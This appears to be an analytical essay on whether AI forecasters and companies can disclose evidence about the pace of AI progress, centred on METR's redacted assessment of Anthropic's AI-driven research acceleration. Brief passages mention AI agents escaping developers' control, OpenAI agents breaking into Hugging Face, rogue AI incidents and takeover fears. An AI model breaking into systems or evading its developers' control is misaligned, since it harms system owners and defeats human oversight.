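| Overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |
| Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Twelve months of progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate would equal almost 23 months at the old pace, or about 17 months if the rate were 1.4 times as fast.

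METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration may not be real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would be a reason to trust the figure for Anthropic alone. A forecaster would want to know which explanation is right, because an extra 40% is much less surprising than an extra 90%.

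METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when progress sped up in late 2025. It also found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life" that this might change soon.

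### The missing evidence

The table above contains most of the numbers behind the public conclusion, but METR had relied more on other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR said Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The motive could be commercial, a concern for safety, or both, as with OpenAI's silence about GPT-4.

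METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

Forecasters may lose the most from not knowing the details of the bottlenecks, because they can infer little about when AGI will arrive from a measured speedup unless they know whether it will last. Suppose AGI needs five more years of progress at the old pace, and progress is now 1.9 times as fast. AGI would then arrive in about 2.6 years if the speedup lasts, and later if bottlenecks reduce it.

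| What happens to the pace after a year | Time until AGI |
| --- | --- |
| It doubles again, to 3.8 times | 22 months |
| It stays at 1.9 times | 32 months |
| A bottleneck returns it to the old pace | 49 months |

Some METR staff saw evidence about which of these was more likely, while other forecasters saw only the 1.9 figure. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted version, noted in her response that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup were also missing, so she had to take her colleagues' word for it.

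Reading all the redacted evidence wouldn't have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic probably doesn't have a definite date that it is keeping secret.

Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks. Two reports are a small sample, but companies may find it easier to let outsiders describe their safety problems than the speed of their research.

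Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than usual. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check, midway through, of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. None of this suggests that the estimate of two is wrong, but most of it would not matter if the dataset had been published.

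Some private data have since become public. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and wrote that AI companies rarely share such data. Each curve shows how one company's pretraining has improved, but forecasters can't compare the two directly, because loss depends on the text a company tests its model on and on how it breaks that text into units. The curves also leave out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

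### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, had at first been sceptical of these reports. His *Anthropic Risk Report* counted 186 pages in the public version, almost all of them meaningfully new, and he was pleased that Anthropic had volunteered so much.

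The public version put an upper limit on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI had made the research significantly faster, but that the company didn't think it had doubled the pace. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was a factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

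The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it could easily have misled a forecaster who relied on it. "Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.3 or 1.97. If AGI needs five more years of progress at the old pace, it is 46 months away at 1.3 times that pace and 30 months away at 1.97 times. Publishing the estimate to the nearest tenth would have removed most of that uncertainty, and it's hard to see how a rival could have used the figure to build anything.

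Whether AI had doubled its rate of progress mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra explains, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase can plausibly be attributed to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

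Cotra thought that by November the public evidence showed Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company had just told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The public statement was therefore based on a private forecast.

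### Why progress looked steady from outside

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument that forecasters could reasonably make from the released models alone, but that no longer worked once METR added Anthropic's internal models to its graph of the index. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The argument was that progress had jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz had always doubted it but considered it valid when only the public models were available.

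A delay before release hides acceleration mainly when the delay is growing. Suppose an index of model capability rose by one point a month until October 2025 and by two points a month afterwards. If the best public model stays 2.5 months behind the best internal one, the public sees a rise of 21.5 points over the following year. That is 1.8 times the old pace, so the public sees most of the acceleration. But if the delay grows during that year from 2.5 months to seven, which is how long OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it, the public sees a rise of only 12.5 points, compared with 12 a year at the old pace, and concludes that almost nothing has changed.

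These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did keep some of its work internal. The August report disclosed a model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A trend based on release dates could not have included it.

Forecasters had tried to detect an acceleration from other public data. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It had grown 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was on course to grow 8 times in 2026. Todd noted that OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. Overall growth would therefore have risen as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company had sped up. For example, if a company with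 revenue of 9 grows 3.5 times a year and one with revenue of 1 grows 10 times, their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year and 5.1 times in the second.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become from the company's statement that each engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024. If engineers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase must therefore mean that AI has also sped up the other work, or that engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's model and conclusions. A reader suggested that people might be testing many more product ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before.

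Anthropic probably knew which of these explanations was closer to the truth, since it could see what the extra code was for. Outsiders had to make assumptions about how the company worked to interpret the number it had chosen to publish.

### From a faster company to faster researchers

METR's result surprised many forecasters. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thought it pointed to much earlier dates than most outside forecasts, including AI 2027. She reasoned that for AI to double Anthropic's overall progress, people there must be working far more than twice as fast.

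She reached this conclusion in four steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. AI had sped up only the methods. If these account for between half and two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Given the uncertainty, she used 2 to 3.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which hadn't sped up. If experiments and labour matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
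3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. She put the speedup needed by now at perhaps 10 times.
4. Anthropic staff informally estimated that internal models were making them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close.

She compared a tenfold speedup to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is much more useful than giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done as one.

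According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had previously forecast a much smaller speedup for 2026, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Redwood Research's April essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows his reasoning. Greenblatt didn't believe Anthropic's reported fourfold productivity gain, and wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if it were true. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

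Cotra's first two steps also work in reverse, so we can check what overall speedup each productivity estimate would have implied.

| Estimate of how much AI speeds up staff | Implied speedup of overall progress |
| --- | --- |
| 1.55 times (Greenblatt, April 2026) | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 2 times (Anthropic's heaviest AI users, median, November 2025) | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 4 times (Anthropic, April 2026) | 1.5 to 1.7 |
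| 12 times (Anthropic staff, autumn 2026) | 2.2 to 2.6 |

The last figure should be somewhat lower, because the table leaves out Cotra's point about easy improvements running out. These are rough calculations, and it was never clear exactly what Anthropic's staff meant by "productive". But someone who had believed the April figure would have expected an overall speedup of around 1.6 times, which is closer to METR's estimate than Greenblatt's forecast was. His low estimate of how much AI was helping staff is enough to explain most of his error, even if he was right about how research works.

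### Had insiders been saying so all along?

Mowshowitz had little sympathy for forecasters who were surprised. He wrote that people with private information "were already shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim and timelines were short, and he asked why anyone had expected other people with access to react differently.

Mowshowitz made minor updates after METR's report because he had already made the major ones, and he had good evidence for them. About six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a document describing the model's tests and risks) had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The card for Anthropic's new Haiku model had estimated the acceleration in the index at about 1.7, so METR's additional internal models raised a published estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9.

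Most other forecasters learned mainly that the company's numbers were believable. Suppose a sceptical reader counted only half of the 70% gain that Anthropic had reported, and so believed in a speedup of 1.35 times. METR then reports a speedup of 1.9 times, and the reader trusts METR enough to count 90% of that gain, which raises the estimate to 1.81. If the reader had still counted only half, the estimate would have risen only to 1.45. Nearly four-fifths of the increase therefore comes from greater trust, and the rest from the higher figure.

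People often doubted self-reported speedups from AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its heaviest AI users estimated their own speedup at a median of two times and an average of over three. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated, and observed that if they were true, even the most aggressive scenarios had underestimated progress. When the LessWrong user wunan shared Wijk's comment, someone replied that they didn't believe the figures, because METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

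That was a good reason for doubt, and Anthropic had given others. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its case about automated research. METR criticised the staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before it could automate all of it. In April, Greenblatt complained that almost no information was public about the survey behind the figure of four times. If Anthropic had published the questions and the spread of answers, outsiders might have known how far to trust that figure.

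Mowshowitz's argument works better for insiders' measurements than for their predictions. Someone who believed everything insiders said would also have believed the dates they announced, including Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027, which still looks unlikely to come true. Listeners also can't learn much from insiders' alarm if the same people would have sounded it anyway. It would have been sensible to keep doubting the dates while taking the reported speedups more seriously, but few people seem to have done both.

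According to Mowshowitz, METR hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. Its staff understood AI measurement as well as anyone outside the companies, and the internal evidence changed their minds. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that they should have listened earlier. It is also evidence that private data can persuade careful people when public statements don't.

Other forecasters soon moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected their reactions. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had argued in 2023 that people overrate the harm of speeding AI up, now thought that AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project responded to the report by forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction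 but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### One company in an unusual year

Anthropic is only one company, and it invited METR in. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid progress could attract investors and make the case for slowing down more urgent. A company whose research had stalled would have had much less reason to open its records, so an estimate from a company that volunteers may be higher than the industry average. The figure of 1.4 with all developers included also suggests this, although there are other explanations for it.

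METR's assessment also covered a period when private information was unusually valuable. In a year of steady progress, someone with access to Anthropic's records would mostly have learned that the old trend was continuing, which outsiders already believed. The assessment doesn't show that Shlegeris's 2.5 months was too low, since he was estimating a delay and METR was measuring a rate. But together they suggest that the same delay can quickly come to hide more progress. At 1.9 times the old pace, someone 2.5 months behind is missing nearly five months of progress at the old pace.

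Secrecy doesn't explain all of the year's forecasting errors, either. Cotra's January predictions were too low partly because she gave too little weight to a faster trend that was already public.

Insiders also lack evidence about what happens after AI has automated most of the research, because no company has reached that point. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, is a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher with longer timelines. They agreed on more than Patel had expected, but Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Anthropic's redacted data on bottlenecks might narrow the gap over the next year or two, but they can't show how long AI will need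 to master work that nobody has tested it on yet.

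## Can forecasters show enough to be checked without giving away what is sensitive?

Forecasters can publish more than a date without revealing sensitive reasoning. In the 2019 exchange in which Vaniver defended secrecy, the critic suggested that forecasters publish a full probability distribution, say what percentage of it came from technical views they wouldn't share, and explain the rest, such as base rates and past trends. The critic thought forecasters would lose very little by naming the type of reasoning that persuaded them. Explaining the rest might be slightly riskier, because somebody could use it in capabilities research.

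The critic wanted this because silence has four costs:

- Safety researchers whose reasoning nobody has checked are more likely to be wrong about AI, and so to do less relevant research.
- People waste effort working out each other's arguments from scratch and deciding whom to trust.
- People find it harder to coordinate, because they lack common knowledge of what everyone believes and why.
- Outsiders, including other AI researchers, take the safety field less seriously.

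Partial disclosure does more to reduce wasted effort than to catch mistakes. Readers no longer have to guess what kind of argument the forecaster is using, but the hidden part may well be the part that most needs checking.

The critic also cited a precedent, the idea that an AI might improve itself and rapidly become far more capable. Some twenty years earlier, people could have kept this idea quiet in case AI builders tried it, but the critic thought publishing it had clearly been right. That looks less clear now that AI companies are openly trying to build self-improving AI, though they would probably have thought of it anyway.

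Vaniver objected that a partial list of reasons can look complete. If someone has five reasons for keeping a discussion private but can state only three, listeners may judge the case on those three. Saying only that "the considerations add up to no" would at least not mislead them. Readers may misjudge a timeline in the same way if the forecaster publishes only the arguments that are safe to share.

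Admitting that something is missing can also hurt the person who admits it. Vaniver gave the example of a student who hopes to become a government policy analyst and hides an unpopular opinion. If the student says "I want to hide my views on this", a future employer learns that there is something to hide.

### What a partial statement could look like

A forecaster could deal with much of this by publishing two probabilities, one based on public evidence and one based on everything. Here is an invented example:

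> I give AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2031. On public evidence alone I would say 25%. The difference comes from one technical argument that I won't publish. I worked it out myself, and it doesn't depend on how many chips companies can buy.

Moving from 25% on public evidence to 40% overall takes private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. A reader who fully trusts the forecaster but would have said 10% on public evidence can apply the same ratio and get 18%. If bad news about chips later lowers the forecaster's public estimate to 15%, the reader can update the overall forecast to about 26%. The forecaster also states that the private argument didn't come from someone else, which helps anyone combining several forecasts.

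The critic's single percentage would be harder to use. Suppose "60% of my view is private" describes a weighted average, with an overall forecast of 40% and a public part that implies 25%. The private part must then imply a 50% chance of AGI, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%. If only 30% of the view is private, that figure rises to 75%. But the forecaster may not have meant a weighted average.

Nobody can check the private part of the statement. A forecaster could present a hunch as a technical argument, and could answer any successful criticism of the public part by saying that the main argument is private. Giving two numbers limits this a little, because a forecaster who keeps saying 25% based on the public reasoning and 40% overall will gradually lose credibility if events keep matching the lower number.

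This format suits Alice, the imaginary researcher with a dangerous idea, better than the engineer whose company had secretly halved the doubling time of task length. If rivals learned that private evidence had cut the engineer's forecast from four years to two, they would know that the company had found something important.

### Sealing the reasoning until later

A forecaster can also use a cryptographic hash function to prove that they had a particular argument today without showing it to anyone until later. The function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single comma in the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same one.

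1. The forecaster writes down the reasoning and adds a long random string at the end.
2. They run the whole text through the hash function and publish the result somewhere that reliably records the date.
3. When the reasoning is no longer sensitive, they publish the text, including the random string. Anyone can run it through the same function and check that the results match.

The random string stops people from guessing the hashed text. If that text were only "AGI in 2029, 50%", a reader could try 50 possible years with 100 possible percentages, and a laptop could hash all 5,000 combinations in under a second.

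Until the forecaster publishes the sealed text, readers know only that it exists, so they can't find mistakes in it or use it to choose a career. But sealing can eventually show whether people who say they have secret reasons really have them. Conjecture, for example, could have sealed a note about chain-of-thought prompting and opened it a month or two later, once others had published the technique. If many forecasters did this, outsiders could estimate how often such secrets turn out to be real and important, instead of arguing about it in the abstract.

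Sealing proves much less if the forecaster can seal several drafts. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers. Someone who seals all 32 and later opens only the right one will seem to have predicted everything correctly. The hash still proves that the text was written beforehand, but readers don't know about the other 31.

The best defence against forecasters revealing only their correct predictions is a public register on which each forecaster lists every sealed prediction and the date it will be opened. Readers could count any prediction still sealed after that date as wrong. This would also penalise forecasters whose argument was still dangerous to publish, so they would need a way to postpone the opening, perhaps with a trusted person's approval. Forecasters could still seal other drafts under false names, but they would have to explain why a prediction under their own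 name wasn't on the register.

A forecaster can seal each step of an argument separately and open the harmless steps first. Readers would get part of the argument sooner, but the forecaster could open only the steps that had turned out well.

### Building a record on nearer questions

Forecasters can earn some trust without revealing their reasoning by publishing probabilities for questions that resolve within months. A well-calibrated forecaster who always says 80% or 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50% (lower is better). Luck can hide that difference over a few questions, and it takes about 28 independent questions before the expected gap is twice the typical error due to luck.

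Forecasting questions about AI are rarely independent, because one very good model can settle ten benchmark questions at once. Thirty predictions about a single year may therefore tell us only as much about a forecaster's skill as a handful of independent ones. Forecasters can also make their records look better by choosing easy questions, so somebody else should choose them.

A record of short-term forecasts is a good test of whether someone has inside information. If company staff are about 2.5 months ahead of the public, as Buck Shlegeris guessed, they should be noticeably better than outsiders at predicting what AI will do next quarter. But they might do well only because they have already used the next model, so their accuracy would be weak evidence that they understand what will happen in five years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-range accuracy was almost unrelated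 to people's views about long-term risk.

### Letting someone else look

A trusted intermediary can see the private reasons and report publicly on how strong they are. For an individual forecaster, one discreet expert can do this. AI companies need more formal rules, and METR has been trying some out.

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and they shared private information, including trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote each company a private report, the company decided which private facts METR could publish, and METR then wrote a public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to block it, whereas some earlier agreements had required their approval.

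The companies had the right to redact any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not note when other interesting details that supported its main claims were removed.

A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved private information for the public report. This could bias what readers see even if every published sentence is true. Suppose ten companies take part, four get alarming results, and three of those four leave. Readers see seven companies, one with alarming results, and conclude that the rate is about 14% when it is actually 40%. METR could reduce this bias by announcing at the start which companies had joined, though fewer might then agree to join.

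By October METR had a better rule for redactions. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR explained that it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Such a disclosure reveals almost nothing that a company wants to keep secret, but it lets readers tell whether a report is complete or relies on hidden evidence, as METR's assessment of Anthropic's research did.

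METR was frank about how much it depends on the companies' goodwill. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant. One reader described the problem as the evaluator needing the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR has criticized Anthropic's work despite this dependence. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published both its original review and an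 updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what METR had thought before the company responded.

That is decent evidence that METR will criticise a company's argument in public. It's weaker evidence that METR would accuse a company of hiding something, since the company could then stop cooperating. In a 2025 review, METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it acknowledged that its methods wouldn't have worked against a developer trying to game them.

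### Who chooses the intermediary?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a building it shares with some of them. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

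The comparison with banks is the weakest part of Amodei's case, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But METR doesn't need a regulator's power to stop Anthropic in order to tell forecasters accurately how fast the company's models are improving.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company uses evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish evidence and conclusions. They should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, so it meets the financial condition fairly well. The operational condition is harder to meet,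 because METR needs a company's permission to study its internal data.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others. Having more evaluators could increase scrutiny, but it could also let a company choose a lenient one. In the earlier example, one discreet expert's confirmation raised the odds that the reasons were strong by a factor of 4.5. If a forecaster quietly asks three such experts and names only one who agreed, weak reasons will pass 49% of the time, provided the experts' mistakes are independent. The confirmation then raises the odds by a factor of only about two. Forecasters should therefore name the expert before the expert reviews their reasons.

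Intermediaries also give thieves a new target, and one that holds secrets from four competing companies is more tempting than any one forecaster's laptop. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that let them run public AI models at its expense. It also disclosed that in May attackers had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

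Even an honest evaluator who keeps secrets safe can misjudge the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Readers would still have to trust that METR, where Cotra works, wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult scientific questions. They could also tell which evaluators were competent, so companies would find it harder to hire lenient ones. Her example was METR's report on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR described its methods without publishing its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could still interpret the results about as well as she could.

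She also wanted companies to learn from each other's published safety practices, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. But companies say they want to prevent competitors from learning their training methods. Evaluators can therefore publish their evidence more easily about whether a model is safe than about how soon a better one will arrive.

### Asking, and then insisting

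On 27 November 2026 the chair of the House of Commons business and science committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment and requested the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

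The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and narrowed the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the material but argued that a committee could still read it in private. His logic is sound, since a rival can't use a document it never sees. Anthropic could reasonably answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, though it has already trusted METR with the same information.

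The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested in November that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require the company to answer. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea, saying that Congress should want to see the full METR report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know. He would have preferred fewer redactions in the public version, but accepted the redactions as necessary for there to be a report at all.

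The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was already using such powers to investigate AI safety incidents. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 17 October that the agency had sought both companies' records on these incidents. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives nine days later. Investigators could ask for data on the pace of research in the same way.

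Officials can use a subpoena to get the measurements and internal forecasts that a company already has, including ones that would embarrass it, but not a forecast that nobody has made. Staff who expect a subpoena may stop writing their forecasts down. Officials would need technical help to understand what they received, and if they kept it confidential, the public would have to trust politicians' summaries as it now trusts METR's.

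Companies can use subpoenas too. *OpenAI's Subpoena Drama* describes a sheriff's deputy bringing one from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had supported a California AI transparency bill. The subpoena demanded private messages, including some with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Insiders who explain their reasons privately to an outside forecaster can't be sure those messages will stay private.

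### What California requires

The bill that Calvin supported, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of AI. The state keeps these summaries out of public records.

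Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. Keeping the original has some of the advantages of a sealed prediction, because developers can't lawfully discard the text if it proves embarrassing.

SB 53 should give forecasters more regular evidence than voluntary promises did. Transformer reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. But the law doesn't require companies to say when they expect AGI or how fast their research is accelerating, so a company can comply fully and still reveal almost nothing about its timeline. Several experts Transformer cites wanted companies to publish more of this information, including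 forecasts and detailed projections of risk for the coming months and years.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo wants companies to reveal much more about their internal systems. He used to think openness about AGI would be harmful because it would start a race that the least careful competitor might win. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* explains why he changed his mind.

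He came to think that rivals were already racing and would go about as fast as they could whether or not a company announced its progress. He also expected the Chinese government to find out through spying. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In his view, an AGI project that kept quiet would similarly leave its own public uninformed without slowing its rivals much.

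A few dozen people would have to work out whether the new AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. If the AI was safe, that group might gain unprecedented power. Kokotajlo had hoped that well-meaning people would reach AGI first, but now thought that even they would be tempted to abuse it.

His compromise keeps the models themselves private, so that terrorists can't run them, but lets the public know what they can do. Once a company's AI reached certain benchmark scores, the company would have to:

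- publish the best results that any of its internal models had achieved
- let at least 10,000 outside researchers use those models under close monitoring
- publish its argument that it wasn't endangering people, and let employees criticise that argument publicly without approval.

The list of internal results would help forecasters most. Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announced a major new capability three to nine months after they first had it. With the list, forecasters wouldn't have to guess the delay, and a company couldn't hide an acceleration by taking longer to release its models. The results wouldn't reveal how the company had achieved them.

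A company could still tune its models to the published benchmarks or avoid running the test that would trigger disclosure, so someone else would need to choose the tests and run them on a schedule. Rivals would also learn exactly how far behind they were, which makes close races more dangerous in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Kokotajlo's answer depends on rivals already working almost as hard as they can. That claim should be examined first, because if it's wrong, the public leaderboard could cause some of the harm he used to fear. He said he was less confident in these proposals than in his reasons for opposing secrecy.

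### Betting without explaining

Prediction markets let insiders reveal a conclusion without giving reasons. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of roughly 30%. Suppose an engineer knows that a company will release a model next week, and a contract on that release trades at 30 cents. If the engineer buys enough of the contract, the price might rise to 80 cents. Everyone else learns that the release is probably close, but not what the model can do.

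A bet is more credible than an announcement because the trader loses money if the forecast is wrong. But outsiders can't tell from the market price whether the buyer is an engineer with good information or a rich enthusiast with none. They also can't tell how the forecast should change when news arrives, which is the main thing they need the reasons for.

Insiders who trade on confidential information also risk their jobs and may break the law. In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, including Polymarket. Even if such trades make prices more accurate, a company has good reason to object, because rivals can see the prices too. Staff might also try to influence the event they bet on, such as by delaying a release. Traders who expect to lose to insiders may leave the market, until the insiders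 have nobody to trade with.

Prediction markets are least informative about the distant dates that timeline forecasters care about. Suppose a contract that pays $1 in nine years if AGI has arrived costs 40 cents, and an insider is sure the true chance is 50%. The expected gain is 25%, or about 2.5% a year, which is less than many safe investments pay. The same gain on a bet about a model release next month would be excellent. Insiders who want to make money will mostly bet on next month's release, and the price of a contract on AGI in the 2030s will mostly reflect what the public believes.
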